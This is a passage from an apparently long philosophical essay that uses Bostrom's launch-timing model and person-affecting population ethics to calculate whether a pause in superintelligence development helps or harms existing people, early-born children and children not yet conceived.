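The table leaves out ordinary deaths like Ben's and describes roles, not particular people. A longer pause would add later-born children but no early-born ones, because the number of early-born children depends only on when the unpaused launch would come. A ten-year pause starting in 2030 would bring the number of later-born children to 1.34 billion.

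Suppose that *N* later-born children will exist if there is a pause, and that an unpaused launch has a chance *p* of ending in catastrophe. If a successful launch does not affect fertility, the expected number of later-born children without a pause is

(1 − *p*) × *N*

At a 10 per cent risk, this is 27 million fewer than with the pause. A successful launch could make up the expected difference only if it raised births over the two years by 11 per cent. Since many of the children would already have been conceived, conceptions after the launch would have to rise by about 18 per cent. At a 1 per cent risk, the expected shortfall is under 3 million, and a modest change in fertility could outweigh it. So catastrophe is the main reason the totals might differ if the risk is 10 per cent or more, but fertility deserves more attention if the risk is very small.

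About 100 million of the children described as "never born" in this example would already be in the womb on 1 January 2030. A person-affecting view that counts people from some point in pregnancy would treat some of them as existing people whom the catastrophe killed, and the rest as people who never came to exist.

Children due after January 2032 are neither early-born nor later-born. Under both policies, they will exist only if the launch succeeds.

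## What does delay cost a newborn, and what does it buy, compared with an adult?

Early-born children will exist whether or not we pause AI, so a wide view can treat them much like people already alive. Both groups gain from a pause if AI becomes safer in the meantime, and both lose if some of them die before a successful launch could have saved them. But children who have survived infancy die at a lower rate than the population as a whole, so they lose less by waiting. We can estimate the difference with Bostrom's model. He built it for existing people and measures everything in expected years of life, but it also works with a child's death rate.

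### Launching now or never

The model's simplest version compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. At a constant yearly death rate, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so a rate of 0.07 per cent gives about another 1,400 years.

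If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 98.6 per cent.

A newborn has more to lose than an adult with 40 years left, because she can expect 73 years without AI. But this only lowers the highest risk she should accept to 95 per cent. Her age matters more if a successful launch would add fewer years. For a launch that adds only 20 years, Bostrom finds that someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. By the same reasoning, a newborn should accept at most 22 per cent.

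### Choosing a date

Few people who want a pause want a permanent one, so the more useful version of the model is about when to launch. Bostrom sets the hazard before the launch, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year. The hazard after a successful launch, *m*₁, is 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year as researchers make AI safer. If that proportion is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. The formulas use the equivalent continuous rate of decline, *r*, which is −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105.

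Someone alive today has a chance *S* = e^(−*m*₀*t*) of surviving until a launch *t* years away, when the risk will be *P* = *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Her expected remaining life in years is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *S* × (1 − *P*)/*m*₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years she would have after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance that she lives to see it and that it succeeds. Her expected life is longest if the launch comes after a delay of

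*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes 2 percentage points of risk. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and four in five of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. After that, each further year removes less risk while ordinary deaths continue at the same rate.

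Here are some of the best delays in Bostrom's basic table:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

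A higher initial risk justifies a longer wait, but the effect of the speed of safety progress is less obvious. If progress is very fast, most of the danger is gone after a year or two, and there is no reason to wait longer. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime. The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow and the initial risk is high. If the risk is 99 per cent and never falls, it is best never to launch.

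Safety progress may not be steady. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, and then run out of easy problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the next year, at 5 per cent for five years, and at 2 per cent from then on. The best pause lasts for the first sixteen months, which would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10.5 per cent. If we could also control how soon the system is ready, it would often be best to finish it quickly and then pause for a while.

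### Too many deaths

A hazard of 2.5 per cent is much too high for a short delay. It implies that about 205 million of the world's 8.3 billion people will die in the next year. Bostrom's own figure for yearly deaths, 62 million, is only about 0.75 per cent of the living. The UN projections used earlier imply nearly the same rate over the ten years from January 2027. Births exceed population growth by about 690 million in that period, which means about 690 million deaths, or 0.8 per cent of the population a year.

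The model gets the average lifespan right but the number of early deaths wrong, because it gives everyone the same hazard at every age. Under a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent, a fifth of us would die within ten years, and 8 per cent of us would live for another century. Real death rates are low for decades and then climb steeply. The error doesn't matter when the choice is between launching now and never, because that calculation uses only average remaining life. But the choice between launching now and launching in ten years depends on how many people die in those ten years. After that, everyone still alive faces the launch, and their old death rate no longer applies.

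Lowering the hazard changes the best delay a great deal. The table below shows the best delay under Bostrom's formula for lower hazards and an initial risk of 20 per cent. I use a hazard of 0.8 per cent for people alive today and 0.4 per cent for early-born children.

| Yearly fall in risk | Hazard of 2.5% | Hazard of 0.8% | Hazard of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
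| 10% | 0.7 years | 11 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |

In the second row, correcting the death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to eleven years. The conclusion that the best delay is usually short therefore depends heavily on the death rate, except when safety progress is so fast that a short delay is enough or so slow that no delay is worthwhile.

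The best launch date is eleven years away for adults and eighteen for children, but each group would keep most of its gain from waiting if the launch came at the other's best date. With risk falling by a tenth each year, a child's expected life is about 161 years longer if the launch comes at her best date than if it comes at once. She still gains 145 of those years if it comes at the adults' best date. Adults would keep about four-fifths of their gain if everyone waited for the children's date. Both groups would lose much more from launching at once than from launching at the other group's best date.

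A hazard of 0.8 per cent implies that people alive today will live another 125 years on average, so it would be far too low for a pause of fifty years. Even within a decade or so the rate will rise a little as those people age. The figure is also an average over people with very different prospects. A woman of 85 would probably die before the launch if there were a ten-year pause. A healthy 22-year-old in a rich country would lose almost nothing, because her death rate is already the one that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everybody. When these two rates, *m*₀ and *m*₁, are equal, his formula has no best date, and waiting longer is always better for her as long as the risk keeps falling.

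In one variation that comes close to her case, Bostrom supposes that ordinary mortality falls to 1/1,400 before superintelligence is launched, perhaps because of a medical breakthrough, while safety progress starts fast and then slows as in the scenario above. The best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 18 if it is 80 per cent. At 20 per cent it stays at 1.3 years, because the easy safety gains have been made by then.

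### A ten-year pause

From here on, suppose that without a pause, superintelligence would be launched in three years, at the start of 2030, with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With a pause, it would be launched in thirteen years, at the start of 2040, when the risk would be lower. How much lower must the risk be for the pause to be worthwhile?

The first three years make no difference, because anyone who dies in them dies under both policies. We can therefore start counting in 2030. A person alive then can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years if the launch goes ahead. If it waits until 2040, she can expect some years of life during the pause, and 1,400 years afterwards if she survives until the launch and it succeeds. Let *q* be the risk in 2040. At a hazard of 0.8 per cent, she has a 92.3 per cent chance of surviving the ten years and can expect to live 9.6 of them. The pause breaks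 even when

9.6 + 0.923 × (1 − *q*) × 1,400 = 1,120

which gives a *q* of 14.1 per cent. The risk must fall by 5.9 percentage points for people now alive to gain from the pause.

For an early-born child with a hazard of 0.4 per cent, the chance of surviving the ten years is 96.1 per cent, and the expected time lived is 9.8 years. The pause breaks even at a risk of 17.5 per cent, so a fall of 2.5 points is enough. Bostrom does not make this comparison, and the figures below come from applying his assumptions about life after a launch to different death rates:

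| Yearly hazard | Share who die during the pause | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 22% | no fall is enough |
| 0.9% | 8.6% | 6.8 points |
| 0.8% (people now alive) | 7.7% | 5.9 points |
| 0.4% (early-born children) | 3.9% | 2.5 points |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.9 points |

The top row shows how much the original danger from AI matters. If 22 per cent of people died during the pause, it would not be worthwhile even if it made AI completely safe.

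The average for early-born children is probably below 0.4 per cent. As the birth figures showed, a little under 4 per cent of children die before their fifth birthday. A child born just before the 2030 launch would face nearly all of that risk during the pause, plus a smaller risk between five and ten, so her chance of dying over the decade is about 4 per cent. Most early-born children will be older. Two-thirds will have had their first birthday by January 2030, and nearly all will have survived the first few weeks, which are the most dangerous. A smaller fall in risk would therefore probably justify the pause for the group. I keep the 0.4 per cent figure because it is less favourable to the view that children gain from waiting.

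The average also hides large differences between countries. A newborn in the richest countries can expect to live over 25 years longer than one in the poorest, and infant deaths account for part of the gap. Poor children therefore seem to lose the most from a pause, but how much they lose depends on whether superintelligence would get treatments to them, perhaps by making their countries richer. Existing medicine could already prevent many of those deaths if it reached these children. To the extent that superintelligence would fail to deliver treatments, a pause harms them less than the model implies.

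This pause is good for early-born children and bad for adults only if safety improvements reduce the risk by between about 1.3 and 3.4 per cent a year. The final, slow phase in Bostrom's scenario, at 2 per cent a year, is in this range. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it will be 7 per cent by 2040 and both groups will gain, with about 92 more years of expected life for someone alive today and 141 for an early-born child. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, it will still be 18.1 per cent by 2040 and both groups will lose.

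Nobody knows which rate is realistic. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that the risk would have been 50 per cent if superintelligence had arrived that year, and that solving the alignment problem would take about fifty years. Together, these estimates imply that the risk falls by one percentage point a year. A fall of ten points over a decade would be more than enough for both newborns and adults to gain from a pause. But McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and if they are even moderately too optimistic, adults would lose.

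### What the extra years are worth

So far, a year of life in the thirtieth century has counted as much as one in the 2030s. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in several ways. The table shows what each of them does to the fall in risk needed in the ten-year example:

| How we value years of life | People now alive | Early-born children |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |
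| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Each extra year adds less | 4.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | none | none |
| Discounted at 3%, and life twice as good | 18.3 points | 14.1 points |

A better quality of life after the launch makes little difference by itself, because the 1,400 years already outweigh the ten years of waiting, and doubling their value only widens the gap. But some people's lives would improve more than others'. Bostrom points out that people who are ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A healthy child may be as happy during a pause as she would be afterwards, so she would lose less by waiting ten years than an adult in constant pain would.

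Discounting can strengthen or weaken the case for a pause. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth as much as 33 years starting now. A person who discounts this much gives the next ten years a lot of weight, and a pause delays the moment when she might be killed. If life after the launch is no better than life before it, she should want the pause even if the risk stays at 20 per cent. An early-born child would gain from it even if the risk rose to 24 per cent. But if life after the launch is twice as good, discounting gives her a reason to want it sooner. A ten-year delay reduces the present value of life after the launch by a quarter, so the pause is worthwhile only if it removes most of the risk.

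I doubt we should give the discounted figures much weight for children. The model already accounts for the chance of dying first, so the discount is purely a preference for having good things sooner. Adults may have that preference about their own lives, but a child who hasn't been born has expressed none, and it is not obvious why we should choose one for her that makes her life at forty matter less than her life at ten.

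The case for giving each extra year of life less value than the last is stronger. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Drawing on research in health economics, Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years rather than 35 times. This makes people more cautious, so the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is about a third smaller for adults and two-fifths smaller for early-born children. However, the evidence comes from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so applying it to lives of over a thousand years is speculative.

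His calculation also counts only life from today onward, ignoring the years people have already lived. If we count whole lives, the newborn has more at stake in a catastrophe, because she would die having had almost no life, while a seventy-year-old has already had the years that matter most.

The "full cup" idea takes this further. On this view, dying before about seventy is bad for a person but living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that can hold only so much. Suppose that years after seventy count for nothing. A child born just before the 2030 launch could then expect about 55 of her 70 years if the launch went ahead at 20 per cent risk. With a ten-year pause she could expect slightly more, even if the risk didn't fall at all, and any fall in risk would add to that. Since a newborn can already expect to live to about 73, it would also be hard to justify exposing her to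 a risk close to 20 per cent merely to improve her chance of reaching seventy. People already over seventy would have no years that count to lose either way, though they might still want the better quality of life a launch could bring.

Bostrom grants that the best launch date would be much later if this idea were right, but he rejects it. He thinks it seems plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, all of which superintelligence might cure. Even now, very old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after seventy has value, but it doesn't show that a person's second century is worth as much to her as her first. A weaker version of the idea, on which later years have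 some value but less than earlier ones, would still favour the young.

Perhaps we should also give extra weight to those who are worst off. If they are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, this would favour newborns. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. He describes a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to fifty, but there is only one dose. Their total lifespans are the same, and it seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years so far.

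On that measure, he argues, the young in rich countries are better off than their elders because they can expect to live longer in total, so their interests should count for somewhat less. He thinks the pattern is less clear in poor countries, because so many infants die. This measure weights people by how long they could expect to live without AI. The conclusion changes if we weight them by how long they actually live. Most of those who die during a pause will be old, whereas a catastrophe in 2030 would kill every early-born child before her third birthday or soon after. If we give priority to those whose lives turn out shortest, we therefore have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if the old do somewhat worse as a result. We also have a reason to prevent infant deaths during the pause, but far fewer children would die that way than in a catastrophe.

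### Other dangers during the wait

People waiting for superintelligence also face wars, pandemics and other dangers. McAleese distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or a large asteroid strike, build up for as long as we remain vulnerable to them. Step risks come from a single event, such as the launch of superintelligence.

McAleese's figures come from estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in 2020, before today's AI systems existed. They put the combined state risks at about 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would reduce AI risk by one percentage point, so he concluded that the state risks alone would give us little reason to hurry. But he was counting only existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. For people alive today, ordinary mortality is 0.8 per cent a year, over 250 times greater than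 the state risks, and it is the main reason a pause would harm them.

Other new technologies are a larger worry. From Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, McAleese calculates a risk of about 8 per cent this century, not far below Ord's 10 per cent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, this adds 0.08 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death, if we assume, pessimistically, that each such catastrophe would kill everyone and that a successful launch would have prevented it. To be justified, the ten-year pause would then have to cut AI risk by 6.6 points instead of 5.9 for people now alive, and by 3.2 instead of 2.5 for early-born children. The increase is the same for both groups, but it is proportionally larger for the children because their other risks are so low.

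Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than to fall. AI systems short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or bring on a major war, while new medicines would need years of trials before they saved many lives. In his scenario of fast and then slowing progress, doubling mortality during the wait cuts the best pause for a 20 per cent risk from sixteen months to under seven months. If dangers of this kind raised an early-born child's hazard from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, she would need the same 5.9-point fall in AI risk as an adult does now.

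Age also matters in a longer pause because someone with fifteen years to live faces these dangers for at most fifteen years, while a child may live through the whole pause. At 0.08 per cent a year, a fifty-year pause would give the child a 4 per cent chance of dying in some other catastrophe, compared with about 1 per cent for the older person. McAleese proposes slowing other dangerous technologies as well as AI, and speeding up work that protects against them. That would make the pause less dangerous for children, but governments would have to agree to restrain several technologies at once.

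## Is a child who is never born because of a catastrophe counted as a loss?

One role is that of a child born in 2035, halfway through the ten-year pause. With the pause, someone will fill this role and will be about five at the launch. Without the pause, there is an 80 per cent chance that someone will fill the role, be born after a successful launch and can expect a very long life. There is a 20 per cent chance that nobody will fill it, because everyone who could have been a parent died in 2030.

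Adults and children born before the catastrophe would die in it, so they clearly have something to lose. It is less clear that anyone loses when a child is never born. Wide views let one possible child stand in for another, but here no other child is born. Meacham's theory doesn't cover uncertainty, so a wide view needs a further rule for risky choices.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes a choice with the same structure. We can toss a coin and create a woman called Eve only if it lands heads, in which case her life will be worth 10. Or we can create her however it lands, with a life worth 9. Someone with a wide view could follow any of three rules:

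1. The lost-life rule counts a role in every outcome and gives it a value of zero where nobody fills it. Tossing the coin is then worth 5 to Eve on average, so we must create her for certain.
2. The outcome-by-outcome rule compares a role only in outcomes where someone fills it whichever option we choose. If the coin lands heads, Eve gets 10 under one option and 9 under the other. If it lands tails, she exists under only one option, and her good life adds nothing. We must toss the coin.
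3. The if-born rule asks how well the person who fills a role can expect to fare, given that there is such a person. Eve can expect 10 with the coin and 9 without it, so again we must toss it.

Not pausing is like tossing the coin, since it makes a later-born child less likely to exist but gives her a longer life if she does. The philosopher Melinda Roberts thinks we may choose either option in Eve's case, and Thomas finds this plausible. None of the three rules allows both options, though one of Thomas's own theories does.

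### The ten-year pause with everyone included

We can now add the 1.34 billion later-born children to the example, alongside the 8.3 billion people now alive and the 0.4 billion early-born children. The following illustrative calculation applies Bostrom's assumptions about life after a launch to each group. Neither Bostrom nor Thomas makes this calculation.

People now alive neither gain nor lose from the pause if the risk falls by 5.9 percentage points, but to combine them with the other groups we need their losses and gains in years. If the risk is still 20 per cent in 2040, each of them loses about 76.5 years from the pause [1,120 − (9.6 + 0.923 × 0.8 × 1,400)]. Each percentage point by which the risk falls reduces that loss by 12.9 years [0.923 × 0.01 × 1,400].

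A later-born child's prospects with the pause are the same under every rule. At a yearly hazard of 0.4 per cent, a child born at a random point in the decade lives 4.9 years on average before the 2040 launch and has a 98 per cent chance of surviving until then. If *q* is the risk in 2040, she can expect

4.9 + 0.98 × (1 − *q*) × 1,400 years

With *q* still at 20 per cent, life expectancy with the pause is about 1,103 years. The two rules compare this with different figures. Under the lost-life rule, a later-born child can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years without the pause, so the pause shortens her expected life by 17 years. Under the if-born rule, she can expect the full 1,400 years without the pause, because she exists only if the launch has succeeded, so the pause shortens her expected life by 297 years.

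The outcome-by-outcome rule also depends on how the 2040 launch would go in the outcomes where the 2030 launch would have succeeded. Suppose that a launch that would be safe in 2030 would also be safe in 2040. In those outcomes, which have a probability of 80 per cent, a later-born child has 1,400 years without the pause and 1,377 with it, so her expected loss is about 18 years. This loss stays the same however much safer AI becomes, because all the extra safety comes in outcomes where no one would have filled her role without the pause.

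| | Number of people | Years each loses if the risk stays at 20% | Years each gains per point of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8.3 billion | 76.5 | 12.9 |
| Early-born children | 0.4 billion | 34.1 | 13.5 |
| Later-born children, lost-life rule | 1.34 billion | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Later-born children, outcome-by-outcome rule | 1.34 billion | 18.2 | 0 |
| Later-born children, if-born rule | 1.34 billion | 297.2 | 13.7 |

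Multiplying by the number of people in each group and adding the results gives the totals below. The pause breaks even when the fall in risk equals the loss divided by the gain per point.

| Who counts | Loss if the risk stays at 20% (billions of years) | Gain per point (billions of years) | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 635 | 107.3 | 5.9 points |
| People now alive and early-born children | 649 | 112.7 | 5.8 points |
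| Everyone, lost-life rule | 672 | 131.0 | 5.1 points |
| Everyone, outcome-by-outcome rule | 673 | 112.7 | 6.0 points |
| Everyone, if-born rule | 1,047 | 131.0 | 8.0 points |

Adding the early-born children hardly changes the result, because people already alive outnumber them twenty to one. The later-born children matter more, and adding them can move the result in either direction. For a pause to break even, the risk would have to fall over the decade by 2.9 per cent a year under the lost-life rule, 3.5 per cent under the outcome-by-outcome rule and 5 per cent under the if-born rule, compared with 3.4 per cent if only people now alive are counted.

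Assuming a constant hazard understates deaths among the later-born children, since children are most likely to die in their first weeks. If 3.5 per cent of the later-born children died before 2040 instead of 2 per cent, each of the last three figures would rise by about 0.2 points. Some of the 8.3 billion will also die before 2030, but leaving them out makes almost no difference.

### A chance of being born and a number of births

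Thomas's aim is a theory that respects the procreation asymmetry and also tells us what to do under uncertainty. The asymmetry combines the neutrality principle with a duty not to create people with bad lives. Three principles do most of the work, and each says when we must treat two choices in the same way:

- We must treat them alike if every person has the same chance of each combination of fates in both. (One such combination is a life worth 10 under one option and no life under the other.)
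- We must treat them alike if, however events turn out, the same number of people face each combination of fates in both, whoever those people are.
- We must treat them alike if one is simply a larger copy of the other, with every person's prospects repeated the same number of times.

Together, these principles imply that a theory's verdicts in cases without uncertainty determine its verdicts in cases with uncertainty. Suppose five children are due, and without a pause each has an 80 per cent chance of being born. In one situation, either all five will be born or none will. In another, exactly four will be born, and each child is equally likely to be the one who is not. Each child has the same chances in both situations, so we must treat the situations alike. Since it doesn't matter which four children are born in the second situation, we must treat it, and therefore the first, like a choice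 in which four particular children are certain to be born.

A 20 per cent risk that all 1.34 billion later-born roles stay empty is morally like a certainty that only 1.07 billion of them will be filled. Whether an empty role is a loss depends on whether having fewer children is a loss, and Parfit and Meacham differ on this question about extra people.

If we may have four happy children when we could have had five equally happy ones, then by Thomas's principles we may also leave each of five children with an 80 per cent chance of existing. The lost-life rule forbids this, so anyone who accepts the rule must reject either the neutrality principle or one of Thomas's three. The if-born rule also conflicts with Thomas's principles. Under that rule, we compare all five children with the children of the pause when each of the five might not exist, but we can compare only four when we know which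 one won't exist.

Thomas's own wide views avoid this by comparing averages. For people who would exist under only one option, the average is their expected total welfare divided by their expected number. The comparison then covers only as many of these people as both options can be expected to contain. On the version Thomas calls hard, any extra people don't count unless their lives are bad on average. The averages come from a change to Meacham's theory, which pairs people across outcomes in whichever way makes an outcome least harmful. Thomas instead proposes giving equal probability of being correct to every pairing that matches as many people as possible and matches people who exist either way with themselves.

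Thomas does not discuss AI, but we can apply the wide, hard view to the example if we leave out everyone born after 2040. We then compare the 1.07 billion later-born children with the pause to the 1.07 billion without it. This is the if-born comparison with four-fifths of the weight, so the later-born lose 319 billion years if the risk stays the same and regain 14.7 billion for each point the risk falls. The pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by (649 + 319)/(112.7 + 14.7), or 7.6 points.

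On Thomas's soft version, extra good lives can justify a choice but cannot require it. It never forbids the option with the greatest expected total welfare, so its lower limit is the same as the lost-life rule's. A pause is therefore wrong if it cuts the risk by less than 5.1 points, required if it cuts the risk by more than 7.6, and optional in between. The soft version also gives Roberts's verdict about Eve. Pummer's idea that happiness gives us a permitting reason to create a life seems to support the same conclusion, although applying it to a pause is an inference.

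Thomas's argument for the soft view starts from the fact that any long human future will include some bad lives. If the good lives could not make up for them, we would have to let humanity die out. So good lives must be able to justify creating some bad ones, and it would be puzzling if they could not also justify a small loss to people already here. The published version of the paper, *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* (Thomas 2022), offers new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm.

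Others find the hard view more natural, and in a talk on the paper Thomas calls the wide, hard combination probably the most popular. Roberts points out that if we could either feed a starving child or create a happy one, we should feed the starving child. In the AI example, if the risk falls by 5.5 points, the pause takes about five years from each living person in expectation. On the soft view, a government may impose this loss for the sake of children whose absence would have wronged nobody.

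Thomas applies these views to a different extinction risk, which people now alive could remove only by making themselves worse off. In that example, extinction would not harm them, and none of the views requires them to make this sacrifice. But an AI catastrophe would kill people now alive, so the views can require a pause for their sake alone if it reduces the risk enough.

### Treating an empty role as a lost life

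No author considered here proposes the lost-life rule for a case like this. Parfit comes closest, since he counts existing as a benefit. Extending his view to risky choices by adding up expected benefits gives the same total as the lost-life rule. But his view, unlike the rule, also gives weight to how much each person receives.

Meacham might seem to support it too, since he remarks that we could measure harm by a person's expected well-being. Thomas takes this to be Meacham's proposal for uncertain cases and warns that, if we treat non-existence as zero, it comes close to the view that we should maximise total welfare. In Thomas's example, we can either give Adam and Eve lives worth 10 each, or give Adam 15 for certain and create Eve, also at 15, only if a coin lands on its edge. The second option lowers Eve's expected welfare from 10 to almost nothing, which outweighs Adam's gain of 5,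 so the rule forbids it. Yet the asymmetry permits us to leave Adam at 10 and make sure that Eve never exists.

Supporters of the rule might make an exception for roles that are certain to stay empty. But then the later-born children would lose nearly everything if a catastrophe in 2030 had a 99.9 per cent chance of happening, and nothing if it were certain. It is hard to believe that a difference of 0.1 percentage points could matter so much.

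The lost-life rule also seems to require too much. If a policy raised the chance of the later-born children existing from 80 to 100 per cent and affected nobody else, the rule would require us to adopt it. But as Thornley (2024) points out in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, person-affecting views typically imply that, other things equal, we never have to make it more likely that extra people will exist.

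The lost-life rule avoids a sharp line that the other rules draw. Under those rules, a baby born the day before the catastrophe loses 1,400 years of expected life, but a child who would have been conceived a week later loses nothing, although the two would have had much the same life. Many of us would mourn both losses. Supporters of person-affecting views can reply that only the baby ever existed, and that this difference is the whole point of their theory. I think they are right that the lost-life rule gives up too much of the theory to count as a version of it, but it might still be the correct rule if we should care about people who never exist.

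### Comparing outcomes one at a time

The outcome-by-outcome rule is more closely connected to Meacham's theory. The basic rule of least harm, combined with Thomas's three principles, requires us to work out the harm in each outcome and choose the option with the least expected harm. The philosopher Michael McDermott proposed something similar. But these theories compare individuals, so we are inferring that the method should also apply to roles.

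We can defend the rule by considering what we would do if we knew how the 2030 launch would turn out. If we knew that it would kill everyone, the later-born children would be extra people, and their happiness would not require us to pause. If we knew that it would succeed, the pause would only delay its benefits for them. We would not have to pause for their sake in either case, and this suggests that we don't have to when we don't know which case we are in.

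Thomas considers this kind of argument in another choice about Eve. We can create her with a life worth 1 if a coin lands heads, or with a life worth 10 if it lands tails. Whichever way it lands, someone who knew the result would be permitted to choose either option, because they would only be choosing whether to create a person with a good life. But choosing the life worth 1 seems gratuitous. Thomas is unsure what to say about this case on its own, but the wide theories, the lost-life rule and the if-born rule all require the life worth 10. The outcome-by-outcome rule permits both options, because there is no outcome in which Eve exists under both.

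The rule has worse consequences when a life might turn out badly. Suppose Eve's life will be worth 100 unless a coin lands on its edge, in which case it will be worth −1. If we minimise expected harm, the tiny chance of a slightly bad life counts against creating her, and nothing counts in favour, even though her life will almost certainly be excellent. The rule would therefore forbid us to have almost any child, which is why Thomas rejects the expected-harm approach. We could repair it by letting good lives make up for bad ones. This would leave the break-even point at 6.0, because the earlier example contains no bad lives.

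The rule also ignores many of the deaths that a pause should prevent. Suppose one pause leaves a 14 per cent risk and another removes all the danger. When we compare each with not pausing, the later-born children count equally in both comparisons, although the first pause might be followed by the deaths of over a billion of them. (The rule does prefer the safer pause if we compare the two directly, because the children exist under both.)

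### Comparing lives on condition that someone is born

Hare's and Frick's theories seem to support the if-born rule, since both make our concern for a child depend on there being one. Neither theory covers cases where we don't know whether anyone will exist, so their support for the rule is again an inference.

Comparing prospects is a natural approach when you will have a child in any case. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe a choice between having a child in your turbulent twenties and having a different child in your thirties. The first is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and the second is certain to be fairly satisfied. One way to choose is to ask which child would have the better prospects. No one objects that the child you decide against will never live, because that is true of one of them whichever you choose.

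Using the same method for later-born children makes a launch in 2030 look much safer for them than it is. Without a pause, children are born after 2030 only if the launch succeeds, so judging the launch by how well those children do leaves out the chance that it fails.

This is why, under the rule, later-born children lose from a pause even if it removes the risk completely. They can expect 1,377 years with such a pause, while the children born without one can expect 1,400. If the 2030 launch had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, we would still count 1,400 years for each of the 1.34 billion later-born children if we didn't pause, although there would be only a one in ten chance that any of them would exist. Under Thomas's wide views, we would compare only 134 million children in that case, and the number falls smoothly towards zero as catastrophe becomes more certain.

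Thomas also gives a direct counterexample to comparing people's welfare on condition that they exist. One option creates Eve for certain with a life worth −10, and the other creates her only if a coin lands on its edge, with a life worth −11. If she exists, she is slightly better off under the first option, so the comparison favours it. But it is plainly wrong to guarantee someone a terrible life to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly worse one.

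We must also decide how cautious to be on these children's behalf. Someone who grew up under the threat of a launch might be warier of risk than someone born after a safe one. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that we should not be guided by attitudes that our own choice creates. If we judged each option by the attitudes it would give the child, we might have to raise her in a slightly worse place because living there would make her fonder of taking risks. The totals above avoid this problem by counting expected years for everyone, whatever their attitudes to risk.

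The if-born rule gets one thing right. A child born during the pause who dies in 2040 has lost something, and the children born in the unpaused world never faced that danger. A wide view should count her loss, and Thomas's averages do. They also give less weight to the safer lives in the unpaused world when those lives are less likely to exist. If we want a person-affecting rule, I think Thomas's is the best of those considered here.

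### A pause that removes all the danger

At Bostrom's hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, even a ten-year pause that makes AI completely safe is slightly worse for people now alive than no pause. They can expect 8.8 + 0.779 × 1,400 years of life with it, or about 1,099, which is 21 fewer than without it. Counting the children born during the pause might change this conclusion.

Suppose the children's hazard stays at 0.4 per cent. The living lose 173 billion years and the early-born children gain 94 billion, which leaves a net loss of 79 billion. Under the lost-life rule, each later-born child gains 257 years, because the pause turns an 80 per cent chance of a long life into a near-certainty. Together, the later-born children gain 345 billion years, so the pause becomes worthwhile, with a net gain of 266 billion.

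The later-born children lose from the pause under the other two rules: 24 billion years under the outcome-by-outcome rule and 30 billion under the if-born rule. The overall losses are then 103 and 109 billion years, and the pause remains a mistake.

The reversal depends on giving the children a lower hazard than the adults. If everyone faced 2.5 per cent a year, the living and the early-born would lose 181 billion years, and under the lost-life rule the later-born would gain 165 billion, so the pause would fall short by 16 billion years. A rate of 2.5 per cent is far too high for a ten-year delay, so the example is useful mainly for showing how differently the rules treat a pause that almost breaks even for the living.

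### What if a safe launch becomes dangerous?

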